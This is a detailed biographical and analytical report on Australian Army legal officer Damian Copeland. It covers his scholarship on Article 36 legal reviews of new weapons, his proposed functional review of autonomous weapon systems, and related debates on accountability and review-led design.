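# Damian Copeland: Australian Army legal officer and scholar of weapons law

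## Army service and the legal review of new weapons

Damian Copeland is an Australian Army lawyer and scholar who specialises in legal reviews, which assess, before a new weapon enters service, whether international law permits its use. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty on international armed conflicts that supplements the 1949 Geneva Conventions, requires every state that has joined the treaty to conduct these reviews. Copeland carried them out for the Australian Department of Defence, wrote a doctorate about them, and by 2024 ran the directorate responsible for them. In *Lawful by Design*, a 2025 episode of a technology podcast, Assaad introduced him as a director of Article 36 Legal, an advisory firm.

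Autonomous weapon systems (AWS) have made legal review more important. Once activated, an AWS can select and attack targets without further human action, though definitions vary. In an essay for Articles of War's *AWS Legal Review Series* (2024), Copeland, by then a colonel, noted that states were still debating whether AWS needed new law. Until they agree on new law, a state that wants to field an AWS has to use the legal review to satisfy itself that the weapon complies with existing law. The Australian Defence Force (ADF) also relies on legal review for artificial intelligence (AI). According to Defence Connect's *ADF outlines its AI responsibilities as it weighs up benefits*, the ADF will review all weapons and means of warfare, which can include uses of AI.

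### Soldier and reviewer

Copeland has over thirty years of military service, according to *Damian Copeland*, an author's note from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). The University of Queensland's *Dr Damian Copeland* page lists service in Iraq, Afghanistan, East Timor, Cambodia and Somalia, without dates. It also lists an honours degree in law from the Queensland University of Technology and, from the Australian National University (ANU), a postgraduate diploma, a master's degree in law and a later doctorate.

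Copeland joined the Army Legal Corps in 2006, according to ANU's *Damian Copeland*, a student profile from Copeland's doctoral years. Thirty years of service must have begun well before that, but ANU lists no earlier postings. Copeland was a lieutenant colonel at the time of the profile. After 2006, Copeland served in the Department of Defence's Directorate of Operations and Security Law in Canberra, completing legal reviews of "a range of new weapons" entering Australian service. The profile doesn't name the weapons or date the posting. Australian Defence Magazine wrote in mid-2025 that Copeland had conducted legal reviews for Defence for over 15 years, which puts the first of them around 2010 or earlier. The magazine dates Australia's formal adoption of legal reviews to 2005, so the system was still new when Copeland began.

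The daily work is mostly reading and asking questions. In Britain, for comparison, one lawyer at the Ministry of Defence's doctrine centre follows a new technology through its development and then leads the review (DCDC, 2016). The lawyer asks for every relevant document as soon as it exists, including trial reports, live firing results and computer modelling, and gets somebody to explain the technical parts. The finished advice cites all this in footnotes, so that a reader can see which facts support each legal conclusion. If the weapon's use or capability changes later, the lawyers review it again.

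Australia has a similar trigger for legal review. The Department of Defence's *Defence Instruction Administrative Policy* (2020) requires staff to involve Defence's lawyers at every formal decision point in the study, development or purchase of a new or "materially modified" weapon. Such a weapon cannot enter service until the lawyers have reviewed it.

### What Article 36 requires

Under Article 36, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The review covers the Protocol and every other rule of international law that binds that state, so two states can properly reach different answers about the same weapon. Australia, for example, has joined the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions, but some states have not. The duty also covers purchases, so a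 state can't assume that the country that built a weapon has already reviewed its legality.

Read literally, the phrase "some or all circumstances" would cover almost every weapon, because a soldier can commit a crime with any rifle. Reviewers avoid this by asking about the weapon's normal or expected use. In *International Law and Weapons Review*, Jevglevskaja describes the purpose of a review as keeping a state from using a new capability that is inherently unlawful, or that nobody could use lawfully in at least certain circumstances.

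Copeland and Lauren Sanders, another Australian Army legal officer, argued in *Developing an approach to the legal review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sanders and Copeland, 2020) that states outside the Protocol must also conduct legal reviews, since every state has to ensure that the weapons it uses in armed conflict are lawful. They conceded that it is less clear when the duty begins for these states.

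The obvious weakness of these reviews is that nobody outside the state checks them. A United Nations report on lethal robots, which the ICRC reprints in its online casebook, called the process "internal introspection, not external inspection". Reviews depend on good faith, and no state has to disclose their results. As a modest remedy, the report suggested encouraging states to be more open about the procedure they follow.

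### The traditional review, step by step

International humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict, regulates the use of weapons through weapons law and targeting law. Weapons law prohibits or restricts weapons because of what they are or the effects they have. For example, it prohibits poison gas whoever the target is. Targeting law governs how armed forces carry out attacks. They must direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives (distinction), refrain from an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage (proportionality), and take feasible steps to verify targets and spare civilians (precautions).

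The traditional review, as Copeland calls it, tests a weapon mainly against weapons law. International law sets no method for reviews, but in the 2024 essay Copeland found four broad steps in the practice of states.

The reviewer first determines whether the item is a weapon, means or method of warfare under the state's own definition. In Sanders and Copeland's account, the reviewer also identifies the weapon's normal or expected use at this step, and the rest of the review depends on that use.

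The next step is to check for specific prohibitions and restrictions. A checklist that the Australian Department of Defence released under freedom-of-information law runs from the 1868 St Petersburg Declaration, on explosive projectiles under 400 grammes, through the treaties on expanding bullets, biological and chemical weapons, blinding lasers and anti-personnel mines, to the 2008 cluster munitions convention. It also includes the 1967 Outer Space Treaty and ends with a catch-all for any other law binding on Australia.

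If no specific rule settles the matter, the reviewer applies two general prohibitions. The first forbids weapons that cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering, meaning harm to combatants beyond what the military purpose calls for. The second forbids indiscriminate weapons, which are those that users cannot direct at a specific military objective or whose effects they cannot limit as the law requires. A standard example is a rocket too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city.

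In the last step, the state applies its own policy, which may be stricter than the law. The 2020 article by Sanders and Copeland describes a broader version of this step that includes the Martens clause, a long-standing formula under which the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience still protect people where no treaty does. The difference matters because a government can change its own policy but not the Martens clause.

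The Australian checklist does not fit this scheme exactly, because it also cites the Protocol's articles on proportionality and precautions, which belong to targeting law. This is consistent with Copeland's claim, which is only that the traditional analysis "does not normally extend" to the targeting rules.

### A machine gun under review

A hypothetical review might concern a heavy machine gun that a soldier aims and fires. The gun is plainly a weapon, normally used to fire bullets at enemy troops and light vehicles, and no treaty bans machine guns as such. The ammunition needs more care, because the 1899 Hague Declaration covers expanding bullets and the 1868 declaration covers explosive projectiles of up to 400 grammes, a limit many times the weight of a machine-gun bullet. The reviewer would therefore want the specification of every type of round the army means to buy.

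The evidence on the general prohibitions comes from trials, which provide data on wounds and on how closely the shots group at the ranges where soldiers will use the gun. If a trained gunner can aim at a truck and reliably hit it, the gun is not indiscriminate by nature. Policy might then rule out a kind of round that the law allows. Sanders and Copeland list three recommendations that a review can end with (unlawful, lawful with restrictions on use, or lawful). This gun would probably be found lawful, perhaps with a restriction on ammunition.

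A weapons reviewer can't know whom soldiers will shoot or whether a particular attack will be lawful. Whether a burst of fire down a street is lawful depends on who is there at that moment, what the commander knows about them and what the attack would gain. Those facts don't exist yet when a lawyer in Canberra reviews the weapon. Sanders and Copeland explain that the review of an ordinary machine gun therefore leaves out the rules on sparing enemies who are out of the fight, on taking constant care of civilians and on precautions in attack. The reviewer presumes that the operator will obey these rules, and leaves breaches to the mechanisms that hold individuals and states accountable. In 2024 Copeland said that the review determines whether a weapon is lawful and capable of lawful use, and that responsibility for its actual use rests with commanders and weapon users. A year later he told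 Australian Defence Magazine that in conventional systems with human operators, the legal risk is "typically operational rather than embedded in the system itself".

This division of labour is sensible as long as there is a gunner. Sanders and Copeland argue that if the same gun were mounted on an AWS and defended it without waiting for a human decision, a review would have to examine in detail the rules it could previously leave to the soldier. This problem became the subject of Copeland's doctoral thesis, *The Article 36 legal review of weapons enhanced by AI (autonomous weapons)*. Copeland had been writing about the limits of legal reviews for years before finishing it.

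### From practice to scholarship, 2014 to 2018

The first of these publications dealt more with gaps in the law than with autonomy. In *Legal review of new technology weapons*, a chapter in a book on new technologies and the law of armed conflict, Copeland (2014) considered weapons that employ nanotechnology, cyber operations, space or directed energy, and asked whether states could regulate "tomorrow's weapons with yesterday's laws". A legal review first looks for a specific prohibition and then applies general principles, so when no treaty deals with a technology, the reviewer has only the general principles to rely on. Copeland was concerned that this body of law had developed largely around conventional weapons. For example, a 1995 protocol bans lasers designed to blind people permanently, but it offers little help to someone reviewing a laser that destroys drones in flight.

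Copeland attributed another part of the problem to Article 36, which prescribes no method of review and leaves each state to regulate itself. A reviewer facing an unfamiliar weapon therefore has little law to apply and no agreed procedure for applying it. The chapter ended with the obstacles to future regulation, so Copeland did not treat better reviews as the only possible answer.

By 2016 the focus had moved to autonomy. The University of Queensland lists two conference papers from that year. The first, in Vancouver in May, kept to the wider subject of new technology weapons. In Seoul in September Copeland presented "Nine questions concerning the legal review of autonomous weapons". (The habit of working through questions lasted: the 2020 article with Sanders has six.)

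States that belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms, had also met in Geneva that April to discuss AWS. Article 36 (2016), a British non-profit organisation that shares its name with the treaty provision and helped to found the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, reported in a briefing for the delegates that the ICRC welcomed the importance many states gave to legal reviews but also saw "fundamental questions" about the role of humans in the use of force. That objection is hard for any reviewer to answer, because showing that a machine would comply with existing rules will not reassure somebody who thinks no machine should make the decision to use force.

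Copeland's next publication, "How to Avoid 'Summoning the Demon'" (2017), written with Luke Reynolds, was about how a reviewer might test such a machine. Elon Musk had used the phrase "summoning the demon" about AI three years earlier. The paper appeared in *Pandora's Box*, a journal from the Justice and the Law Society at the University of Queensland. The same volume included Stephens's *Autonomous weapon systems, the Law of Armed Conflict* (2017), on the exercise of responsible judgment.

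Sanders and Copeland later summarised the 2017 proposal, under which reviewers would test the weapon in stages of increasing realism, first examining its code, then running virtual tests and finally physical ones. At each stage, they would separately check how well the weapon performed each task that IHL imposes, in each scenario of use. They would repeat this for each "level of the loop", meaning how closely a human is involved. The human might approve every attack, only supervise, or do neither.

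In the example of the self-defending machine gun, the task might be to recognise that an approaching soldier is surrendering. Engineers would look for the part of the software meant to do this, test it in simulated surrenders in rain and at dusk, and then try it on a range. If it failed, the developers could improve the AI and submit it again, or the state could limit what the weapon may decide, for instance by programming it to require human input before it fires on a person. With a human approving each shot, the gun might pass a review that it would otherwise fail.

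This method finds legal faults while the engineers can still fix them, and it gives a separate result for each task instead of a single verdict on the weapon. Its weakness is that conditions on a test range differ from those in war. Reading the code is the least informative stage for a system that relies on machine learning, since much of its behaviour comes from training data and not from instructions that a person wrote. A system that keeps learning in service can also come to behave differently from the version that passed. Sanders and Copeland acknowledged this problem in 2020, when they called for continuing legal review of such weapons. Even so, the 2017 proposal went further than the traditional review, because it called for testing the machine on duties that a reviewer would otherwise presume the soldier would carry out.

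By then the Australian government put considerable weight on Article 36. The Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which took over the Geneva discussions on AWS, first met in November 2017. At that meeting Australia called a sweeping prohibition premature and pressed for more discussion of legal reviews, according to the Australian Mission in Geneva's *LAWS GGE 13-17 November 2017* (2017). The delegation also predicted that reviews would grow more complex as AI and machine learning evolved, but it remained committed to the existing framework. A general diplomatic statement could not settle how a reviewing lawyer should deal with that complexity in practice.

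In August 2018, Copeland presented a paper entitled "Conducting Article 36 Weapon Reviews of increasingly autonomous weapons" at the International Law Association's conference in Sydney. The same month, Australia gave the CCW Group of Governmental Experts a working paper, "The Australian Article 36 Review Process". Reaching Critical Will credits the working paper to Australia and names no individual author in its *Documents from the 2018 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*.

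## The doctorate and the proposal for a functional review

An early ANU description of Copeland's doctoral project covers both cyber and autonomous weapons, and presents legal review as a way to find out how well IHL can regulate new technology. By the time the university awarded the doctorate in 2023, Copeland had narrowed the project to the question of how states that have joined Additional Protocol I can fulfil their duty to determine whether an AWS is lawful.

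Scholars had written about reviews of weapons that people operate, but hardly anything about reviews of AWS, and no state had disclosed how it conducted them. Since Copeland could not compare national methods, he based the thesis on the wording of Article 36 and the usual practice of states. He concluded that the traditional review cannot determine whether an AWS is lawful, and that states should add a functional review and continue the whole process for as long as the weapon is in service.

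Brill published the research in October 2024 as Copeland's book *A Functional Approach to the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, which has a 2025 imprint date. In the first part, Copeland interprets Article 36 phrase by phrase and sets out the traditional review. The second part describes what states should add to it.

### The drone attack in Libya

The thesis abstract begins with an attack in the Libyan civil war, in which forces allied to the UN-backed government used a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone against convoys of Khalifa Haftar's forces. Copeland called this "the first recorded use of an AWS in armed conflict".

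That goes further than the source. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021) reported that uncrewed combat aircraft "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down convoys and retreating troops. The "or" leaves it unclear which weapon attacked what. The panel added that the autonomous systems "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" to an operator. This describes a capability but does not establish that any particular attack took place without an operator. The panel did not call the attack a first in this passage. In a table of arms transfers, it listed the Kargu-2 simply as a loitering munition, a weapon that circles over an area until it finds a target.

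Others soon raised doubts. In the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), the law professor Hitoshi Nasu pointed out that the panel had not said for certain that unsupervised machines killed anyone. The manufacturer denied that the drone had attacked autonomously in Libya, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*, though it had an interest in denying this. Rešlová, in *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, reprints a news analysis in which two experts disagree. The analyst Zachary Kallenborn thought the panel had "heavily" implied that the drone used machine learning to identify targets. Jack McDonald of King's College London accepted only that the drone was capable of autonomous use.

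Even if the drone did attack on its own, whether it was the first AWS to do so depends on how the term is defined. Israel developed the Harpy in the 1980s to circle for up to nine hours and dive on any air-defence radar it detects. If the Harpy counts as an AWS, somebody may well have used one in war long before 2020.

The "first recorded use" is therefore unproven, and Copeland was more careful elsewhere. In the Lieber Institute's *Holding Autonomy to Account* (2021), Sanders and Copeland wrote only that the panel's report suggested such weapons were a reality. Copeland's 2024 essay for Articles of War mentions the attack without calling it the first. The case for a functional review does not depend on this claim. Kallenborn's observation that a Kargu-2 used autonomously "will look exactly like a Kargu-2 used manually" matters more to reviewers. The difference is in the software, so a reviewer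 who examines only the warhead and its effects will miss it.

### Why the traditional review falls short

Reviewers traditionally leave targeting law largely to the user, as with the machine gun. Copeland argues that this is inadequate for an AWS, because an AWS performs targeting functions itself. A reviewer who leaves out targeting law has not examined the rules that the machine is most likely to cause its users to break, and so cannot say whether it is lawful. Copeland wrote in Articles of War that the legal risks of autonomy come less from the legality of the weapons than from how armed forces use them.

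The second premise needs some care because a machine has no legal duties, a point Sanders and Copeland called "axiomatic" in their Lieber Institute article. The commander keeps the duty to distinguish soldiers from civilians, even when a machine does part of the work it involves.

Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, examines how people and machines divide the work of selecting targets. The operator chooses a category, such as enemy vehicles of a certain type, and the system looks for individual targets in that category. The law requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify the specific person or object they attack. Sari concludes that attackers cannot fully meet this duty when they activate the weapon, because nobody yet knows which vehicle it will find. According to Sari, the ICRC holds that the operator must complete the verification before launch.

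Copeland's argument holds on either view. If Sari is right, the machine helps with the verification after launch, and someone has to establish beforehand how well it does this. If the ICRC is right, the operator needs to know before launch how the machine will behave afterwards, and the review is the obvious place to find out. On either view, a reviewer cannot approve a particular attack months in advance.

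### Eight elements applied to one munition

In Articles of War, Copeland listed eight elements that a functional review may include. They cover only the functions that targeting rules govern. This report illustrates them with an invented weapon, a loitering munition that recognises armoured vehicles, dives on them and explodes. In tests, it recognised every armoured vehicle but also misidentified 2% of civilian vehicles as armoured.

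The reviewer first identifies the IHL rules that govern each function. Recognising a vehicle involves distinction and the duty to verify targets. Exploding near bystanders involves proportionality, and the munition may also have to break off an attack if the crew surrenders. Sanders and Copeland suggested in 2020 that reviewers record this in a matrix, with a line for each rule showing the data the system needs to comply and the effect of conditions such as light, smoke, distance and terrain.

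The next step is to set the standard of compliance, which is how well the munition must perform each function for its use to be lawful. Sanders and Copeland took their standard for human attackers, a "reasonable belief" that a person or object is a lawful target, from the *Galić* case at the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. They thought a state might want to hold a machine to a higher standard. But no court has converted reasonable belief into a percentage, so the state has to decide whether 2% is good enough.

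The third element is the operational context, and the fourth is the technical, functional and performance data. Copeland wants testers to run the system through realistic scenarios that vary the terrain, weather and tactical situation. The reviewer also needs to know how the errors in an average are distributed. If one civilian vehicle in ten is a bus, a 2% error rate could mean that the munition flags one bus in five and no other civilian vehicle. Charles Trumbull, a former US State Department lawyer, described a similar problem in the Lieber Institute's *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025). Trumbull's hypothetical weapon identifies armoured vehicles with 99% accuracy but mistakes one school bus in ten for an armoured vehicle.

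The reviewer then conducts a legal risk analysis, combining the first four elements. The expected number of wrongly flagged vehicles is the number of civilian vehicles in view multiplied by 0.02, which gives 0.2 errors on a desert road with 10 civilian vehicles and 10 errors in a city with 500.

Suppose each place also contains ten armoured vehicles, all of which the munition recognises. About one flag in fifty would then be wrong in the desert, compared with one in two in the city. If the munition meets the vehicles in random order and explodes on the first one it flags, it has roughly an even chance of hitting a civilian vehicle in the city. A reviewer might therefore find the weapon lawful for use in the desert, within a set area and for a limited time, but recommend against letting it choose its own targets in the city.

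Other facts could reverse either finding. If an operator with a video link could easily check each target in the desert, launching without that check might breach the duty to take feasible precautions, even with only 0.2 expected errors. In the city, a curfew might clear the streets. Trumbull suggests using a smaller warhead, staying 500 feet away from schools, and flying at night, when school buses are empty. Trumbull also stresses that the law requires reasonable, good-faith judgments based on the available information, not certainty.

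The 2% figure also leaves out some kinds of harm, such as harm from a correct hit on an armoured vehicle beside a crowded market or from an attack on a crew trying to surrender. In the Lieber Institute article on the Kargu-2, Nasu warned that image processing might fail to recognise retreating soldiers who were unconscious or had internal injuries.

The figure can also change within hours. *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* gives the example of a sandstorm that suddenly makes a reliable system unreliable. Sanders and Copeland imagined a drone that can identify a military objective to the required standard from 300 metres in clear air, but only from 30 metres through smoke or cloud. They would have the reviewer restrict its use accordingly.

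The sixth element is the level of human control needed to keep the weapon's use lawful. For the invented munition, the reviewer might require an operator to confirm every target in a city but let the munition attack without confirmation in a closed-off stretch of desert. The state would then have to test the operator and the munition together, since a tired operator who approves every target the munition flags would leave the error rate at 2%.

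The reviewer must also confirm the lines of human responsibility. In the Lieber Institute article, Sanders and Copeland noted that different people design, program, test, train and deploy an autonomous system, which makes it hard to trace a mistake to one of them. They also asked whether a commander could be guilty of a war crime for deploying an AWS in an environment where the commander knew it could not recognise civilians. In such a case, a written finding that the munition is unsafe in cities could help to show what the commander knew.

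The last element groups reliability, predictability and explainability. Reliability is how consistently the munition performs. Predictability is whether its users can foresee what it will do in a new situation, and explainability is whether anyone can work out why it acted as it did. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, explains that a good test record is not enough, because if nobody can explain how a system tells combatants from civilians, its success may be "more luck than judgement". Buchan also warns that an enemy could change the appearance of a school bus so that the system mistakes it for a military transport. Copeland does not list this danger separately among his eight elements.

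### Three stages in the life of a weapon

Copeland's second proposal is to extend legal review across the whole life of an AWS. In the informative stage, lawyers explain the state's legal obligations to the designers while the design can still change. This matters for Trumbull's precautions, because an operator can keep a munition away from schools only if engineers have built in a way to do so.

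The book provides for an early self-assessment at this stage, which raises the question of whether states can rely on reviews by weapons developers. The same question appears in the notes to *Legal review of autonomous weapons*, an interview with Copeland on the podcast Law and the Future of War. A state that buys a weapon cannot rely on the developer's review, because the duty to review covers purchases too. Buchan adds the practical reason that the buyer may want to use the weapon with other equipment or methods that the seller never considered.

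The determinative stage establishes whether the AWS is lawful before anyone uses it in armed conflict. It includes the traditional steps and the functional review, which the ADF planned to trial from 2024. For a new AWS, the functional review may come first. If a state adds AI to an existing weapon, the functional review may come afterwards, and the reviewer can build on the earlier review.

In the governance stage, the state monitors whether the weapon remains lawful in service. The book discusses certification for particular environments and repeated functional reviews. A unit that takes the hypothetical munition from the desert to a coastal city would need a new assessment even if nobody had altered the software. Sanders and Copeland proposed that a review in the field could deal with small operational changes. More significant changes, such as the introduction of machine learning, might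 need analysis at the strategic level of government.

### Objections and replies

One objection is that Article 36 does not require states to review compliance with targeting law. The text gives Copeland some support, since it requires states to determine whether the Protocol would prohibit the use of a weapon, and the Protocol contains the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions. But how those rules apply depends on the circumstances of each attack. Buchan argues that commanders are often best placed to apply them, because they know the battlefield.

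Copeland answers that an AWS may have no operator making the decision, so the reviewer cannot simply presume that somebody will obey these rules. According to the essay in Articles of War, states "may" adopt the functional review, but they must somehow analyse whether the system can perform its targeting functions lawfully.

In practice, Buchan's approach is close to Copeland's. Buchan wants reviewers to consider whether a weapon makes it harder to comply with targeting law and, if so, to attach conditions to its use. In one of Buchan's examples, an uncrewed vehicle with a machine gun distinguishes civilians accurately at low speed on stable ground in good weather, but much less accurately at high speed on rough ground in bad weather. The reviewer gives commanders a checklist so that they deploy the vehicle only in suitable conditions. A functional review would probably reach the same result.

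A harder objection is that states have not agreed on a standard of compliance. In the Lieber Institute article, Sanders and Copeland replied that each state must develop its own standards from its legal obligations. Those standards may vary with the task and the environment, and would probably be stricter in a complex city than in a remote, uninhabited area. Sanders and Copeland admitted that determining whether a machine meets the standard expected of a person in the same situation would be "challenging, if not impossible".

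This reply gives reviewers a way to proceed but doesn't resolve the disagreement. One state could accept an error rate of 2% while another insisted on 0.1%, and both could say they had conducted a functional review. Sanders and Copeland pointed to one check on lax standards, but it applies only after harm has occurred. A state may have to pay compensation if its weapons cause unlawful deaths or destruction.

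Limited capacity is also a problem. Buchan quotes a 2019 estimate that fewer than 20 countries are known to conduct any legal reviews of new weapons. A functional review also needs engineers, testers and detailed performance data. Copeland lets each state design its own process, which makes the method easier to adopt but also makes it easier to leave out the difficult elements.

The remaining objection is that a system may change after its review. Copeland answers this with the governance stage, but Buchan reads Article 36 as requiring a new review only after a material change to the weapon or a change in the state's legal obligations, not continuous review throughout the weapon's life. Modifying defensive cyber software so that it attacks enemy networks would therefore require a new review, while making a drone lighter to save fuel would not.

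Buchan's rule is easier to apply when engineers make a change on a known date. If the hypothetical munition kept learning from data it collected in service, its error rate could rise from 2% to 5% without anyone deciding to modify it. The state would have to keep measuring its performance to know when a new review was due, so Buchan's narrower rule would still require much of the monitoring that Copeland proposes.

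## Research at the University of Queensland with Rain Liivoja and Lauren Sanders

While finishing the doctorate, Copeland was a part-time senior research fellow at the University of Queensland's law school, on the Law and the Future of War project. Most of Copeland's publications from those years have co-authors, mainly Lauren Sanders and, for one long article, Rain Liivoja.

### The fellowship

The university gives no dates for the fellowship. A note under the November 2020 article by Sanders and Copeland describes Copeland only as an Army legal officer and part-time doctoral candidate. By September 2021 both were signing as fellows of the university, so Copeland's fellowship probably began between those dates. Copeland stayed in the Army throughout, and the 2021 articles carry the usual notice that the views are personal and not those of the ADF or the government.

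The University of Queensland describes the fellowship's focus as the export control, arms trade and sanctions rules that apply to selling or brokering autonomous military systems abroad. Most of the eleven works on Copeland's university page concern legal reviews, and none mentions exports in its title. Sanders, however, published an article on Australia's defence export controls in 2024.

According to the notes for Copeland's interview on the project's podcast, Law and the Future of War, Copeland was also a director of International Weapons Review, an incorporated law firm specialising in reviews of new weapons technology.

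Liivoja, a law professor, led the research group and had attended the GGE talks in Geneva on both academic and government delegations. He wrote one article with Copeland, in 2022, and co-edited a book to which Copeland contributed.

Sanders wrote with Copeland more often than Liivoja did. According to the University of Queensland's *Dr Lauren Sanders*, Sanders spent twenty years as an Army signals and legal officer and received the Conspicuous Service Cross for legal work in Special Operations Command. Sanders and Copeland published four pieces together between 2020 and 2022. They later wrote chapters on reducing the risks of military AI (2024, with Shannon Cooper) and on reviewing autonomous swarms (2025, with Philip Sammons).

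### Who answers for a machine's mistakes

In their September 2021 article for the Lieber Institute, Sanders and Copeland ask what standard a machine must meet and who is responsible when it fails. They divide the first question in two. A state must decide what an AWS has to achieve to be lawful at all, and then how well it must perform in a particular operation.

A state could require the machine to do as well as a person, or it could set a fixed performance target. A fixed target is easier to test, because battles vary so much that there is no agreed level of human performance for the machine to match. The *Galić* judgment offers some guidance for a comparison with a person. The tribunal treated clothing, activity, age and gender as relevant to whether somebody was a civilian, and engineers could build a system to look for the same signs.

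Sanders and Copeland begin their discussion of responsibility with the state, which has to train its commanders to understand what the weapon can and cannot do and bears the risk if it skips the review or sets its standards too low. Additional Protocol I provides for an international fact-finding commission, which states have rarely used. Sanders and Copeland suggest that such a commission might examine how a state conducted its weapon review and what the review found. This would be one of the few ways for an outsider to examine a review.

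An inquiry of this kind needs evidence, but engineers can trace the behaviour of only some neural networks back to their inputs, while others remain a "black box". A state therefore has to decide early what records the weapon must keep, and whether those records need to support a criminal trial or only show who activated the system.

To convict a commander of a war crime, the Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court, normally requires both intent and knowledge. Sanders and Copeland do not say whether a commander who knew that an AWS could not recognise civilians would meet this test. For the result of an act, the Statute treats both as present if the person is aware that the result will follow in the ordinary course of events. A commander who sends an AWS into a crowded town knowing that it cannot recognise civilians therefore faces far more legal risk than one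 who relies on a reviewed weapon with a low, known error rate.

The manufacturer's responsibility is the least settled. Lawyers disagree about whether negligence and product liability law apply in armed conflict, and a programmer may have finished work years before an attack without knowing how others would use the code. Sanders and Copeland describe two situations in which it would be odd not to hold the company responsible. In one, a hidden bias in the system affects how it identifies people of a particular ethnicity. In the other, a company exports an AWS to a state that relies on the company's assurance that the weapon complies with IHL, although legal obligations differ between states. Court cases about self-driving vehicles offer little guidance, because courts have generally held the human controller responsible.

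If an honest commander relies on an honest review and the machine still kills civilians, it may be that no individual has committed a crime, which leaves only the state to answer for the deaths.

### Building the law into the design

A month later, Copeland and Sanders (2021) turned from blame to prevention in *Engaging with the industry*, written for an ICRC blog series on urban warfare. They argued that a review sets only a minimum standard. It can keep an unlawful weapon out of service, but it does not make full use of what the technology could do to protect civilians. They proposed "review-led design", in which lawyers and defence companies work on the problem while the engineers are still deciding what to build.

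They illustrated this with two disasters. In March 2017, during the battle for Mosul, the United States struck a building because two Islamic State fighters were reportedly shooting from its roof. Up to 150 displaced civilians were sheltering inside, and only an estimated six survived. US and Iraqi forces apparently did not know the civilians were there, and bad weather had limited observation for the previous two days. Copeland and Sanders suggested that many small drones, combined with image recognition, could continuously map where civilians are. At the time, people plotted civilian movements by hand using footage from a few expensive drones.

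The other case was the US attack on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, which killed 42 people. US forces had the hospital's coordinates, but the aircrew did not consult their no-strike list and mistook the hospital for a Taliban position. Copeland and Sanders proposed software that recognises protective emblems such as the red cross, and tools that combine information from several sources before a commander decides. They added that the law may require armed forces to use such technology if it exists and is feasible to use.

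The Kunduz case supports the proposal better than the Mosul case does. The information that would have saved the hospital already existed, and an automatic check could have shown it to the crew. In Mosul, the system would have had to detect people entering the building, in weather that had already hampered the drones, and register that they had not come out. The authors warned about biased data and over-reliance on machines, and did not present the technology as a "panacea".

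Their article also raises a stronger objection, which they call the "precision paradox". A strike in a city that would be unlawful with a cruder munition can be lawful with a smaller, more accurate one, so armed forces strike more often and the damage adds up. Better maps of the civilian population could have the same effect. Copeland and Sanders do not resolve this objection, but reply that armed forces are adopting the technology anyway, so lawyers should influence its design.

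They took their practical model from an Australian Department of Defence science report, which had introduced the Legal and Ethical Assurance Program Plan. A system's designer and Defence use this document to discuss legal and ethical requirements during development, so the designer learns early what it will have to prove and may avoid an expensive redesign. According to an editor's note, the Australian government funded the research through Trusted Autonomous Systems, a defence research centre. The centre brings together Defence, arms companies and universities, so it had an interest in the kind of cooperation the article recommends.

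Work on this idea continued after the fellowship's publications. Australian Defence Magazine's *Lawful by Design Industry Workshop* advertises an event in an initiative led by Article 36 Legal, the firm that Copeland later helped to direct. The initiative promotes the same attention to IHL well before a formal review.

### Reviewing software that acts alone

In 2021, Copeland published a chapter on the legal review of autonomous cyber capabilities with Alec Tattersall, a serving member of the Royal Australian Air Force who had set up weapons review processes. The chapter appears in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities under International Law*, where Liivoja and Väljataga (2021) quote its observation that cyber capabilities have "an inherent tendency towards autonomous functionality". They are programmed in advance to perform a task, often where their operator cannot reach them.

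The editors' example is Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010 in the control systems of an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. It needed a person's help to get into the plant's network, but then manipulated data without further instructions. Whether this makes Stuxnet an early autonomous weapon depends on whether software can be a weapon, a question that Tattersall and Copeland also take up. The answer matters in practice because a state that defines weapons, means and methods of warfare narrowly could release a destructive worm without any review.

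If a state does review a worm such as Stuxnet, the reviewer cannot examine wounds or the spread of shots, but can still ask whether the user is able to limit the effects. Stuxnet spread to computers far outside the plant it targeted, although its makers had designed it to do damage only where it found particular industrial equipment. A reviewer would want to know how reliably a worm distinguishes the intended equipment from similar equipment in a civilian power station. This is similar to asking whether a munition can distinguish a tank from a bus, which is why a functional review suits software as well as drones.

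Diplomats have mostly discussed autonomous weapons and cyber weapons separately. Liivoja and Väljataga observed that the Group of Governmental Experts had discussed protecting autonomous weapons from hackers but had "studiously avoided" the idea of an autonomous cyber weapon.

### Which concerns a review can address

In 2022 Copeland, Liivoja and Sanders published a long article in the *Journal of Conflict and Security Law*, "The utility of weapons reviews in addressing concerns raised by autonomous weapon systems". Its question, how far reviews can address those concerns, is also worth asking of the rest of this research. Critics of AWS have several different worries, and a review can address some much better than others. Much of the answer can be inferred from the three scholars' other writing and from the nature of a review.

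Reviews are best at addressing the fear that a machine will attack the wrong people, because testers can measure how often that happens and the state can then restrict or reject the weapon.

Unpredictable behaviour is harder to review. Sanders and Copeland wanted reviews to continue for as long as a weapon can learn, but a new review comes too late if the first sign that the weapon's behaviour has changed is an unlawful attack. It is safer to limit in advance what the weapon may learn in the field.

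A review can support accountability by requiring records and named decision-makers, but it cannot determine whether a court would convict a commander or hold a manufacturer liable.

Human control is also difficult to assess in a legal review because, as Sanders and Copeland noted in 2021, people still disagree about whether "meaningful human control" is a legal requirement or only a moral one. A reviewer can find out whether an operator has the time and information to stop an attack. If the requirement is only moral, though, a weapon without such control could pass the review unless the state's own policy required more.

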